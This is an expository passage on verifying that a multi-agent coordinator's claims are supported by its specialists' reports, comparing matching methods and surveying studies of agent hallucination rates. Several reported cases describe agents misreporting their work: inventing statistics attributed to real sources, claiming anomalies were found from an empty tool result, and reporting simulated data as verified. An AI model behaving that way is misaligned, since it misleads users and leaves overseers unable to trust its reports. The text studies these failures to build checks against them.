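Specialists usually write prose, which has no fields to compare. A developer can have each specialist also return its main figures in labelled fields beside the text. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) describes a mixed system for academic references that compares titles, authors and years exactly and leaves the remaining judgements to language models. The system put 97.55 per cent of 2,450 artificial references in the correct one of three classes.

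Comparing numbers in ordinary prose works much less well. In the software case, $400,000 appears in no report, and "one year's fees" doesn't match "12 months' fees", so a strict comparison would reject two good claims. It would also accept the incorrect "$1.2 million a year", because the number is right and only the period is wrong.

In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) describe a checker that their company sells, which includes a number rule. In a test on 29,320 claims, the rule rejected 107 supported claims and caught 29 unsupported ones. The test had far more supported claims than unsupported ones, so each figure is just under half a per cent of its group. The rule was therefore about as likely to reject a supported claim as an unsupported one.

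Word overlap is the share of a claim's words that also occur in a passage. It allows for changes in word order but doesn't account for what the words mean together. For example, the claim "The software passed its penetration test" shares its two most distinctive words with Security's report that no penetration-test result arrived. The "no" is essential to the report's meaning but barely changes the overlap.

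Embedding similarity can match a claim to a report even when they use different words. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The embeddings of "one year" and "12 months" would be close, for example. But a false statement about a penetration test can be as close to the report as a true one, because both are about the same topic.

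The usual measure of similarity between embeddings also gives two sentences the same score whichever one came from the report, so it can't show that a coordinator has added a detail. For example, "Security found two medium-severity flaws" entails "Security found flaws", but the second sentence doesn't entail the first, and the similarity score is the same in both directions.

Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested a detector that combined embeddings, word-level similarity and a general entailment model. He set its threshold to catch about 95 per cent of unfaithful answers, then counted how many faithful answers it also flagged. It flagged no faithful answers when the unfaithful ones were artificial, made by swapping in the answer to a different question. On answers that ChatGPT had written, it flagged every faithful one. Each of the three methods, used alone on ChatGPT's answers,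 flagged at least 98 per cent of the faithful ones.

An LLM judge, a language model instructed to give a verdict, did much better on ChatGPT's answers. GPT-4o-mini flagged only 7 per cent of the faithful answers, though it also caught only 67 per cent of the unfaithful ones. To compare the two methods at the same catch rate, Sinha loosened the embedding threshold until it also caught about 67 per cent of the unfaithful answers, but it still flagged roughly 78 per cent of the faithful ones. All these answers came from models that are now old, but the weakness is in the embedding measure, and newer models are unlikely to make less plausible errors.

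Similarity is still useful for finding K, because at that stage a passage only has to be about the same subject as the claim. Security's sentence about the missing result meets that requirement, and it is the passage required for the next step.

### Entailment models and LLM judges

A trained entailment model learns from pairs of texts with labels such as "entails", "contradicts" or "neither". Many early models, including the one that failed in Sinha's test, learned from pairs of short sentences. Matching a claim to a report is harder because the evidence may be spread over several sentences.

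*MiniCheck*, from 2024, addressed this with artificial training data. GPT-3.5 split a claim into facts, and GPT-4 wrote a document in which each fact could be inferred only by combining two sentences. GPT-4 then rewrote the document without one of those sentences, so it no longer supported the claim. A model trained on such pairs has to check for both sentences. The researchers trained a model with 770 million parameters, which is small by current standards, on about 14,000 artificial examples and 21,000 from an older dataset.

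LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark built to test MiniCheck, combines ten existing datasets. Each item has a document, a claim and a human judgement of whether the document supports the claim. Contradictions were rare, so the benchmark counts them as unsupported. Its scores therefore don't measure how well a matcher distinguishes claims the document contradicts from claims it merely fails to support. The score is balanced accuracy, so random guessing gives about 50%. MiniCheck scored 74.7% and GPT-4 scored 75.3%, but checking the 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

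The benchmark now has eleven datasets, and the best scores are only about five points higher. As of mid-November 2026, Hobbs and Hinson list Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max as the top published model, with an average of 79.45. Their own system, which checks each part of a claim with two or three models and accepts a contradiction only if two of them agree, scored 79.51, which is a tie. The datasets have been public for years, so any of these models may have seen the answers in training.

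The leading published systems are "decision models", which return a choice and a probability without writing any text. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compares one of them, Jev, with GPT-6 Astra as an LLM judge. Both models judged the same 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact, with nearly the same instructions to use only the supplied evidence and to reject a claim if any important part of it was missing, contradicted, exaggerated or wrong about a number or date. A true claim still counts as unsupported if the document doesn't entail it, which is also the right convention for checking a coordinator.

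Jev scored 73.3 and Astra 73.8, a difference well within the margin of error, yet Astra cost 187 times as much. The two made different mistakes. Jev accepted 23 per cent of the unsupported claims, while Astra accepted 14 per cent. Astra also wrongly rejected 27 per cent of the supported claims, against 18 per cent for Jev, as calculated from the counts that Do Rosario and Atef publish.

The table lists these results alongside those for the simpler methods. The tests differ in material and difficulty, so only rows from the same study can be compared directly.

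| Means of matching | Errors caught | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact comparison with stored records (Basu) | 91% | 4% | No model call |
| Similarity to the tool's output (Basu) | 52% | 18% | $0.01 an answer |
| Embedding similarity, ChatGPT's answers (Sinha) | 95%, set in advance | 100% | Under $1 for the whole experiment |
| Decision model, Jev (Do Rosario and Atef) | 77% | 18% | $0.05 per 1,000 claims |
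| LLM judge, GPT-6 Astra (Do Rosario and Atef) | 86% | 27% | $8.93 per 1,000 claims |

Hobbs and Hinson found the same pattern in a larger sample of 2,992 claims. Two decision models kept about 89 per cent of the supported claims and caught about 67 per cent of the unsupported ones. A general frontier model was stricter, keeping about 80 per cent of the supported claims and catching about 80 per cent of the unsupported ones.

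Price is rarely a good reason to avoid using a judge to check a coordinator's recommendation. At Astra's rate, checking 30 claims would cost about 27 cents, or somewhat more if the reports are longer than the benchmark's documents. That is negligible compared with a $1.2 million purchase. Price matters more for a service that checks millions of answers a day.

Such a service could pass only the doubtful claims to the expensive model. To simulate this, do Rosario and Atef sent Astra the claims on which Jev was least confident. The combination matched Astra's accuracy for $2.92 per 1,000 claims, but it accepted 19 per cent of the unsupported claims. Choosing the same share of claims at random worked about as well, so the saving came from using Astra less often, and Jev's confidence added little. Having Astra reason more, at a higher effort setting, raised its score by only 0.3 points.

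Reported accuracy depends heavily on the measure. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) split chatbots' answers into single claims and had LLM judges compare them with web pages. The judges agreed with human annotators 93 per cent of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with 79.5, because simple agreement can be high when most claims are easy, whereas balanced accuracy gives the unsupported claims half the weight however few there are. *InFi-Check* (2026) reports a macro-F1 of 81.4 for MiniCheck on six datasets, which can't be compared with the 74.7 above because the measure is different.

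No matcher is best on every kind of text. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), MiniCheck and OpenAI's o3-mini both scored 88.9 on claims from Wikipedia, but on answers to experts' questions o3-mini scored 84.4 and MiniCheck 78.8. It therefore makes sense to test a matcher on a sample of the coordinator's own claims before relying on it.

Training on relevant text can matter more than the size of the model. *FISCAL* (2025) trained a larger version of MiniCheck on artificial financial claims and raised its accuracy on similar data from 71.7 to 86.7 per cent. On two financial datasets from other sources, accuracy rose by 6.4 and 4.0 percentage points, which is probably closer to what a company could expect on its own reports.

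Schopf and colleagues also found that small trained models beat larger ones that had only instructions. Their best combination scored 0.60 on F1 weighted by class size, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 scored between 0.43 and 0.49. They attribute part of the gap to inconsistent labels. Some annotators accepted claims that the source only implied, while others wanted an explicit statement, and a trained model can learn such habits from examples. The result is therefore only partly useful for a coordinator check, which needs one fixed standard for "derived".

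*ThinknCheck* (2026) has a compact model write a few lines of reasoning before its verdict, which gives a reviewer more to work with than a bare yes or no. For a derived claim, this reasoning could supply the step that the check has to record, but someone still has to confirm that step. If the step is arithmetic, ordinary software can repeat the calculation.

### Long reports and claims that rest on two of them

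Many matchers can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the check has to divide a long report, score the claim against each part and merge the scores. The usual rule is to take the highest:

> score(c) = the maximum of M(D, c) over all parts D

Here M(D, c) is the matcher's score for how well part D supports claim c. Suppose the claim about the liability cap scores 0.95 against Legal's report, 0.02 against Finance's and 0.01 against Security's. The maximum is 0.95, so the claim passes. The mean, 0.33, would wrongly penalize the claim because two specialists never discussed liability. The minimum, 0.01, would penalize it even more.

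Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, tested these rules on eight sets of long documents with human judgements of their summaries. With the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, the maximum gave a balanced accuracy of 63.3, the mean 58.1 and the minimum 56.5. The 63.3 came from splitting the text at natural boundaries, such as those between documents or sections. Cutting it into pieces of fixed length, MiniCheck's default, gave 59.6 under the same maximum rule. A coordinator's inputs already have natural boundaries, because each specialist returns a separate report.

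Having GPT-4o read all the documents at once worked slightly better than merging separate scores (64.1 against 63.3). But its accuracy changed by as much as 7.8 points on one dataset when Wan and colleagues reordered the documents, so they recommend scoring documents separately. All these scores are far below those on LLM-AggreFact, so a matcher's benchmark result is a poor guide to how it will handle long reports.

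Taking the maximum means that every extra part is another chance to accept an unsupported claim by mistake. If a matcher wrongly accepted such a claim 2 per cent of the time on each part, and the mistakes were independent, it would accept the claim on at least one of 20 parts about a third of the time. A good search for K reduces this risk by leaving fewer parts to test.

A claim about every specialist, such as "All three specialists find the risk acceptable", holds only if each report supports what the claim says about that specialist. The check should therefore score the claim against each report separately and take the minimum. Under the maximum rule, a single favourable report would be enough for the claim to pass.

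Checking a claim one sentence at a time also helps. In one part of LLM-AggreFact, the summaries run to several sentences, and the unsupported ones are mostly right except for one detail. Hobbs and Hinson's system caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its component models, which checked each summary as a whole, caught 21. Many of the extra catches came from checking the sentences separately.

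Neither the maximum nor the minimum score works when a claim needs two reports together. Suppose the coordinator had written, "The vendor's liability is capped at about $400,000." Finance's report gives only a cost, and Legal's gives the cap only in months. Each report alone would get a low score, so the claim would too. Splitting the claim doesn't help, because it is a single statement that follows from two premises.

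The check has to give the matcher both passages at once. *MiniCheck* suggests joining the documents, but its benchmark has no claims whose evidence is spread over separate documents, so its scores don't show how well joining them works.

Hirsch and colleagues begin tracing errors to agents by matching each of the coordinator's sentences to its input documents in two stages. First, a language model reads all the documents and copies out every span of text that supports the sentence, even partly. It also marks each document as supporting the sentence fully, partially or not at all. Software confirms that each span appears word for word in its document, which prevents the model from inventing evidence. A second prompt then tests whether the spans together support the sentence. If they don't, the model gets a description of what is missing and tries again, up to five times.

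Two details of this method need changing for a coordinator check. Hirsch and colleagues drop a sentence if the retries run out. That is fine for estimating error rates, but the claim should go to a person instead when someone will act on the recommendation. Their prompt also lets a statement count as "fully supported" when "most" of its information has support, which is too lenient if the unsupported part is the word "passed".

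Testing all the passages together also avoids having to test each set of them separately. The formal rule refers to every set of passages, and 20 passages can form more than a million sets. If some of the passages entail a claim, adding others that don't conflict with them can't change that, so one test on the full collection covers all the smaller sets. In practice, matchers get worse as the text grows, which is another reason to choose K well.

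Once the full collection passes, the check can remove one passage at a time and repeat the test to find out which are necessary. The claim about the $400,000 cap fails if either Finance's or Legal's passage is removed, so the record should name both specialists.

The record should also show the step between them. A cap of 12 months' fees is $400,000 only if the whole $1.2 million is fees and is paid in equal yearly amounts. If part of the money goes on installation or training, the cap is lower. Neither report shows whether these conditions hold, so on a strict reading the claim is unsupported. It would count as derived if it read "If the $1.2 million is all fees, paid evenly, liability is capped at $400,000."

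## How often do coordinators add claims of their own?

The rate depends heavily on the system and the model that runs it. Hirsch and colleagues compared each agent's text with that agent's own inputs, much as a check on a coordinator does. The inputs did not fully support about one in ten sentences from a coordinator running on GPT-5.2, and probably most sentences from one running on a small open model. Most other researchers have measured something else, such as whether the final text is true or whether any agent made an error at any point.

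### Testing each agent against its own inputs

Hirsch and colleagues studied AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the three highest-ranked open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench, a set of research questions that call for long answers with citations. They used 20 of the questions and sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each. After discarding sentences that needed no citation, they put the rest through five steps, with GPT-5 mini as the judge:

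1. The judge looks for supporting passages in the agent's inputs, using the two-stage matching described in the previous section. If the passages together don't fully support the sentence, it is a hallucination.
2. The judge works out which citations belong to each passage.
3. The passages without citations drop out, and the judge tests whether the rest still support the sentence. If they don't, the error is "uncited input reliance".
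4. The judge looks for the sentence's own citations. If it has none, the error is "uncited output".
5. Only passages whose citations all appear with the sentence remain, and the judge tests for support once more. If the test fails, the error is "insufficient citations".

Of these four errors, only a hallucination is an unsupported claim. The other three are citation mistakes, where the claim is in the agent's inputs. For example, a specialist in AI-Q noted that Berkshire Hathaway expected to keep most of its major holdings whatever their price, and linked to the company's 1992 shareholder letter. The coordinator repeated the point without the link, so its sentence counts as uncited output. In another answer, the coordinator gave the correct average durations of central banks' reserve portfolios but cited a different World Bank document from the one in the specialist's note. A check against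 the reports should flag neither sentence.

Separating the two kinds of error changes the picture considerably. The last column of the table multiplies the two before it.

| Agent | Model | Sentences with a mistake | Mistakes that are hallucinations | Sentences without full support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q, coordinator | GPT-5.2 | 30.9% | 31% | about 10% |
| AI-Q, specialists | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8% | 79% | about 56% |
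| MS-Agent, coordinator | GPT-5 | 16.8% | 0% | 0% |
| MS-Agent, drafting agent | GPT-5 mini | 61.6% | 78% | about 48% |
| MS-Agent, specialists | GPT-5 mini | 46.6% | 92% | about 43% |
| TrajectoryKit, coordinator | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% | most | over 46% |
| TrajectoryKit, specialists | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% | most | over 25% |

The figure for AI-Q's coordinator is about 18 of 193 sentences. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 5 to 14 per cent, and the true range is probably wider because the sentences come from only 20 answers.

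The zero for MS-Agent is less impressive than it looks, because its coordinator only edits a draft that a separate agent writes from the specialists' material. The coordinator's edits stayed within its inputs, but 48 per cent of the drafting agent's sampled sentences went beyond the material it was given. Checking MS-Agent's final text against the specialists' reports means checking both agents' work, so the drafting agent's figure matters at least as much as the coordinator's.

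Hirsch and colleagues read the output of TrajectoryKit's coordinator by hand and noticed that it repeatedly made up precise statistics and attributed them to real sources that didn't contain them. They suspect that hallucination depends more on the model than on an agent's position in the system, since the agents on weaker models hallucinated more and TrajectoryKit used the same small model throughout. That is plausible, but they did not test it by swapping models within one system.

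### What the 10 per cent leaves out

The filter at the start of the test removes small talk, and its instructions also exempt transitions, summaries, conclusions drawn from earlier text, and any "reasoning or inference derived from previous information". A coordinator is most likely to go beyond its specialists' reports in these exempt sentences, for example by crediting a fall in complaints to the new boxes. The 10 per cent figure therefore covers only factual statements of the kind that normally carry a citation, and the rate for a coordinator's inferences could be quite different.

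Counting sentences also gives a higher rate than counting claims. If every AI-Q sentence contained four claims and each faulty sentence contained one faulty claim, then 10 per cent of sentences being faulty would mean 2.5 per cent of claims were. However, the judge's lenient standard for "fully supported" lowers the count.

The judge makes mistakes too. Pairs of graduate students labelled 50 of AI-Q's sentences, and a third student settled disagreements. The judge chose the same label as the students for 76 per cent of the sentences. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.62 between the judge and the settled labels and 0.71 between the students themselves. This agreement is respectable for a difficult task, but disagreement on about a quarter of the labels is a lot when the rate being measured is 10 per cent. The 76 per cent also covers all the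 labels together, so we can't tell from it whether the judge finds too many hallucinations or too few.

### Tracing errors back from the final text

An agent's mistakes matter only if they reach the user, so Hirsch and colleagues also worked backwards from the final text. They first measured citation recall, the share of sentences needing a citation that are supported by the sources they cite. It was 58.7 per cent for AI-Q, 28.5 per cent for MS-Agent and 7.1 per cent for TrajectoryKit.

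For each sentence that failed, they ran the five-step test on the agent that wrote the final text. If they found an error, they blamed that agent and stopped. Otherwise they traced the supporting passages to the agents that had written them and repeated the test on those agents, until they found an error or reached an original web page.

They attributed 84.7 per cent of AI-Q's errors to the coordinator, 14.8 per cent to the specialists and 0.4 per cent to the search tool's summaries. In MS-Agent the coordinator accounted for 52.6 per cent and the drafting agent for the rest. In TrajectoryKit the coordinator accounted for all the errors.

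These shares probably overstate the coordinator's responsibility, because each trace works backward and stops at the first error. Suppose a specialist invents a figure and attaches a link, and the coordinator repeats the figure without the link. The trace stops at the missing link, so the error is attributed to the coordinator and the invention is missed. In TrajectoryKit, 92.5 per cent of the coordinator's sampled sentences had a mistake, so very few traces could have continued past the coordinator.

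Most of the errors blamed on AI-Q's coordinator were citation mistakes. About 30 per cent of its 200 errors were hallucinations, which made up roughly a quarter of all the errors in the final texts. Since about 41 per cent of the sentences failed the recall test, the coordinator's hallucinations again affected about one sentence in ten. The agreement with the earlier estimate is reassuring, though both rest on the same 20 questions and the same judge.

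Low citation recall doesn't reliably show how much a coordinator makes up. MS-Agent's recall was low partly because some of its citations pointed to internal notes, which mean nothing to a reader. Only about 11 per cent of its final errors were hallucinations, compared with 95 per cent of TrajectoryKit's.

The tracing also turned up made-up details that a coordinator had made harder to spot. In AI-Q, a specialist described a procedure for scheduling the size of a computing cluster on Google's Kubernetes service, including commands that don't appear in the documentation it cited. The coordinator condensed this into vaguer advice about "scheduled bounds" and kept the citation. Checking that advice against the specialist's note would pass it, because the note fully supports it.

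### Two changes that improved citations

Hirsch and colleagues tried two small changes to AI-Q on all 50 English questions in the benchmark. One added the instruction "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations" to the coordinator's prompt. The other replaced the specialists' notes with the search extracts of the pages they cited, because those extracts had a mistake rate of only 3.8 per cent.

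| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5 | 87.6 | 52.6 |
| With the added instruction | 69.6 | 91.0 | 52.6 |
| With extracts in place of notes | 69.7 | 94.1 | 52.4 |

Both changes raised citation recall by about five points without a noticeable loss of quality. But the standard errors on the recall figures are 3.2 to 4.1 points, so these gains could be partly or wholly due to chance.

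It is also doubtful that the added instruction reduced unsupported claims. After the change, uncited output fell from 48 to 13 per cent of the coordinator's errors, but all citation mistakes together fell only from 70 to 60 per cent. Hallucinations therefore rose from 30 to 40 per cent of a smaller total. Combined with the recall figures, these shares imply that the coordinator hallucinated in roughly 9 per cent of sentences both before and after the change. The calculation is crude, but it suggests that the coordinator cited more of what it had read and still added about as many claims of its own.

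### Does working in a group help?

In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026) compared a single model with three arrangements of several agents to test whether a group catches claims that a single agent would get wrong.

In the panel, a diagnostician, a pharmacist and a general fact-checker answer separately, and a moderator keeps only the conclusions that at least two of them support. In the debate, three agents revise their answers over two rounds after reading each other's. In the hierarchy, three agents propose answers and three more improve on them. Each arrangement ends with an aggregator, which reads the other agents' work and writes the final answer with its reasons. The aggregator writes up other agents' work as a coordinator does, but it doesn't divide the task into subtasks.

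The agents worked on 200 items from each of three clinical tasks: answering medical exam questions, answering questions about a patient's discharge notes, and finding unsupported statements in discharge summaries. Jang and colleagues ran the tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. All the agents in a group used the same model, with extended reasoning switched off.

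Another model, Gemma 4 31B, split the written reasons into claims and judged them. For the exam questions, it compared each claim with the case, the answer options and a human-written explanation, then with a collection of medical texts if those didn't settle it. A claim counted as a hallucination if the references refuted it ("factual contradiction") or could neither confirm nor refute it ("factual fabrication"). For the other two tasks, a claim counted as a hallucination only if it contradicted the patient's documents or another claim.

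Three arrangements, four models and three tasks make 36 comparisons with a single model. In 24 of them, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Of the other 12, four showed fewer hallucinations and eight showed more. All four decreases came from GPT-5.4-mini, and the increases were spread over the other three models. One or two of the 36 comparisons would probably show a clear difference by chance, but chance alone would be unlikely to produce this split between models.

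Hallucination rates differed much more between models than between arrangements. On the exam questions, 15.3 per cent of GPT-5.4-mini's claims were hallucinations when it worked alone and 13.1 per cent when it worked as a panel. For Llama the figures were 29.7 and 32.6 per cent. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven made little difference.

The groups did give better answers than the single model in 23 of the 36 comparisons. Higher accuracy is therefore not evidence that the reasons contain fewer unsupported claims. In medicine this matters because a doctor may act on the reasons as well as the answer.

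### Changing only the final writer

Jang and colleagues then isolated the aggregator by saving the answers from the other agents in the hierarchy and having a different model write the final answer from them. For the exam questions, the table gives the share of claims that the references refuted.

| Model behind the other agents | Llama as aggregator | GPT-5.4-mini as aggregator |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 14.8% | 4.4% |
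| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.1% | 3.4% |

The rate was high only when Llama filled every role. Either a strong aggregator or strong proposals were enough to keep it down. This seems encouraging at first for anyone who can afford a good model only for the coordinator.

But the aggregator in these tests also sees the original question and any source document, so GPT-5.4-mini could have ignored Llama's proposals and answered the question itself. The result fits that explanation well, because GPT-5.4-mini's rate when working alone was 4.2 per cent. A coordinator that sees only its specialists' reports could not answer independently in this way.

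The scoring is also a problem, because Jang and colleagues compared claims with medical references and patients' documents, not with what the other agents had written. If the aggregator replaced a false proposal with a correct claim of its own, the measured hallucination rate would fall, but a check against the reports alone would flag the claim as unsupported. The experiment therefore shows that a better final writer produces more accurate text, but it can't show how much the writer added.

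In a further test, Jang and colleagues gave each model a list of its own flagged claims and had it answer the same item again. GPT-5.4-mini cut its factual contradictions by 53 per cent, from 4.2 to 2.0 per cent of claims. DeepSeek cut them by 31 per cent and Qwen by 19 per cent, while Llama showed no measurable improvement. Averaged over the three common kinds of error, the models' ranking by improvement matched their ranking by performance in groups. Two rankings of four models would match by chance one time in 24, so this is only a hint about the cause. It suggests that flagging a claim helps only if the coordinator can act on the flag.

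All these rates depend on judgments that people find hard to make. Two of the researchers labelled samples of claims independently and agreed on only 64 per cent of them, for both the exam questions and the patients' documents. The judge agreed with them at least as well as they agreed with each other, but since they disagreed so often, this is weak evidence that its labels are right. The rate of factual fabrication is an upper limit, since a true claim counts as fabricated if the reference texts don't cover it.

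### Whole runs, chains and failures

In *Beyond Final Answers*, Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026) looked at complete runs of a multi-agent system for industrial maintenance. Six anonymised models produced 225 runs on 42 tasks, which included finding faults in cooling equipment and writing work orders. Human reviewers found at least one hallucination in 153 of the 224 runs with a usable label (68.3 per cent). The rate ranged from 52.4 to 81.0 per cent depending on the model.

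Their very broad definition of a hallucination includes skipping a required step, acting outside an agent's role and drawing a conclusion that doesn't follow. Procedural errors made up 38.5 per cent of the hallucinations they recorded, and factual errors 26.3 per cent. A whole run counted as hallucinated if any agent made an error at any step, even if the error never reached the final answer.

In one of their cases, a user asked whether a chiller's water flow had behaved abnormally in a particular week. The analysis tool returned nothing, but the agent that summarised the run told the user that it had detected anomalies. Someone who saw only the final answer would have no reason to doubt it, but a coordinator check should catch the claim by comparing it with the empty result.

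*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) studied chains of agents in which each agent reads everything before it and rewrites the answer. It covered 500 chains of two or three agents on ten general topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the third, while factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The hallucination score combines similarity to a list of reference facts with a language model's judgment, so it isn't the percentage of claims that were false.

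The fall in scores from the first agent to the third could come partly from the change of model, not only from each extra agent removing errors. In the main experiment, the models seem to have run in a fixed order, with GPT-5.3 first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. GPT-5.3's average score matches the first agents' average, and LLaMA's matches the third agents' average to six decimal places. When Jamshidi and colleagues varied the order, chains that ended with LLaMA scored 0.263 and 0.271, and chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338. Those last two scores are still lower than the 0.418 GPT-5.3 scored as the first agent, so rewriting probably helped somewhat.

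They also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. The next agent corrected 35.2 per cent, weakened 19.4 per cent and preserved 21.3 per cent as hallucinations. It made 7.3 per cent worse, deleted 11.4 per cent and "overcorrected" another 3.8 per cent that had been factual. Because they started with the claims in the earlier text and looked for counterparts in the later one, these figures leave out claims that the later agent added itself, which are the most relevant kind for a coordinator.

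In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a language model read the records of 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems and identified where each failure began. In 26 per cent of the runs, the failure began with a fabrication, such as an invented search result or a verification that never happened. In another 42 per cent, it began with a wrong decision made with adequate information.

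In 72 per cent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on that evidence in only seven runs. In one run, a verifying agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. A check that rereads the reports would therefore often have the material it needs to catch an error. However, no human labelled a sample for comparison, and since every run had failed, the figures don't measure how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

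Wang, Wen and colleagues also traced some unsupported answers to the software around the agents. In 25 of 58 runs of Magentic-One, a system with a coordinator and several specialists, a content filter stopped the coordinator, and the software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. They found this by searching the raw records for the crash, so the finding doesn't depend on the language model's labels. A check would rightly flag such an answer if the reports didn't support it, but a developer who then rewrote the coordinator's prompt would be fixing the wrong thing.

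### Why the rates cannot be pooled

These results measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) uses another measure, comparing agents' conclusions on health questions with those of published systematic reviews. The best agent scored 0.337 out of 1 when it couldn't look up the reviews. An agent can lose points on this test by leaving out a finding, even if everything it wrote has support.

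| Study | What it measures | Standard of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirsch and colleagues | Sentences without full support | The agent's own inputs | About 10% for AI-Q's coordinator |
| Jang and colleagues | Refuted or unconfirmed claims in the final reasons | Medical references | 13.1% and 32.6% for panels of GPT-5.4-mini and Llama, exam questions |
| Badave and colleagues | Runs with any hallucination by any agent | The run's record, the task and each agent's role | 68.3% |
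| Jamshidi and colleagues | Average hallucination score of a response | Reference facts and a model's judgment | 0.422 falling to 0.272 |
| Wang, Wen and colleagues | Failed runs that began with a fabrication | The run's record | 26% |
| Jung and colleagues | Correctness and completeness of a conclusion | Systematic reviews | 0.337 at best |

The same coordinator can have very different error rates depending on whether sentences or whole answers are counted. If each sentence has a 10 per cent chance of being unsupported, and the errors are independent, an answer of 11 sentences has a 69 per cent chance of containing at least one unsupported sentence. In the software purchase from the previous section, 50 per cent of the claims are unsupported, but the rate would be 100 per cent if the recommendation were counted as a single unit.

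The standard of comparison matters just as much, and results measured against one standard can't be mathematically converted into results measured against another. Two coordinators could even swap places in a ranking when the standard changes, if one adds many true claims of its own and the other passes on many false ones from its specialists.

The results of Hirsch and colleagues are therefore the best starting point for a check against specialists' reports, but only as an indication of scale. Their coordinators ran on GPT-5.2, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, all older than GPT-6 Astra, the judge in one of the matching tests described earlier. If the model matters as much as Hirsch and colleagues suspect, a coordinator on a newer one may well add fewer unsupported claims to the same material, but the size of any improvement would need to be measured.

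A developer can measure the rate for a particular coordinator with fairly little work. If the rate is around 10 per cent, checking about 400 claims is enough to estimate it to within three percentage points, provided the errors are independent. They usually aren't, because one missing report can lead to several unsupported claims in the same recommendation. Checking a few random claims from each of 100 recommendations therefore gives a better estimate than checking every claim in ten recommendations.

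## How often is the check itself wrong?

A check can flag a supported claim (a false alarm) or pass an unsupported one (a miss). How often it does either depends heavily on how strict it is. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, tested five checkers on 208 human-labelled pairs of scientific claims and passages. The most lenient checker caught 54 per cent of the unsupported claims and raised false alarms on 10 per cent of the supported ones. The strictest caught 97 per cent but raised false alarms on 75 per cent. All five are small or dated models. A current model should make fewer errors of both kinds, but whoever sets it up still has to choose between more misses and more false alarms.

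### Claims that are hard to check

Some kinds of claim cause false alarms, and others slip through. Each of these invented cases shows one kind.

| Difficulty | What the reports state | Claim in the recommendation | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy paraphrase | The vendor answers support requests within one working day. | Customers who ask for help hear back by the next business day. | False alarm |
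| Abstraction over many findings | B delivered late in January, April, July and October. | B's late deliveries were spread over the year. | False alarm |
| Arithmetic | A charges €1.20 a box and B €1.05. | B is 12.5 per cent cheaper. | False alarm |
| Changed units | Each box holds 2 kilograms. | Each box holds 2,000 grams. | False alarm |
| Lost hedge | There may be an exit fee. | There is an exit fee. | Miss |
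| Negation | The vendor supplied no penetration-test result. | The vendor supplied a penetration-test result. | Miss |
| Right fact, wrong subject | A charges €1.20 a box and B €1.05. | A charges €1.05 a box. | Miss |
| Partial support | Security found two medium-severity flaws. | Security found two medium-severity flaws, which the vendor has fixed. | Miss |
| Unrelated passages joined | The retailer changed its boxes in April. Complaints fell in May. | The new boxes reduced complaints. | Miss |

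Checkers raise false alarms on paraphrases because they rely too much on shared wording. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) measured how many of a claim's two-word sequences also occur in its source. The five checkers they tested, all now dated, rejected supported claims more often when this overlap was low and accepted unsupported claims more often when it was high. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that closely copied the source's wording. A checker can therefore easily miss an unsupported claim if the coordinator copied a sentence from a report and changed one word.

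Other false alarms occur because the check is too strict. In *Peerify*, Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) extracted 500 claims from scientific papers and had models check them against the same papers, so any rejection was a mistake unless the claim had been extracted wrongly. Depending on the model and the search method, 10 to 26 per cent of the claims were not labelled "supported". In a sample of 150 of these failures, 55 per cent occurred because the model had the right passage but required some detail, such as an exact count, to be repeated word for word. In another 36 per cent, the search had missed the passage. Comparing a claim with the complete reports before flagging it would prevent the search errors but not those caused by strictness.

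Judges can also fail to give a verdict when a claim generalises from the evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) lists a case in which a judge had a description of some rules but did not decide whether they were "very strict". Coordinators write many claims of this kind because much of their job is condensing several findings into one statement.

The mix of errors varies with the subject. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, trained a small checker and sorted its mistakes:

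- On general text, the most common mistake was accepting a claim because its wording resembled the source (5.3 per cent of all examples), followed by failing to combine information from several sentences (4.6 per cent).
- On scientific claims, 41.4 per cent of the errors came from excessive caution and 32.8 per cent from confusion over negation or time.
- On claims based on school mathematics problems, 43.2 per cent of the errors were failed calculations.

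This checker has only a billion parameters, and a current model would rarely fail at sums like these. The results are a better guide to which claims are difficult than to how often a good checker fails.

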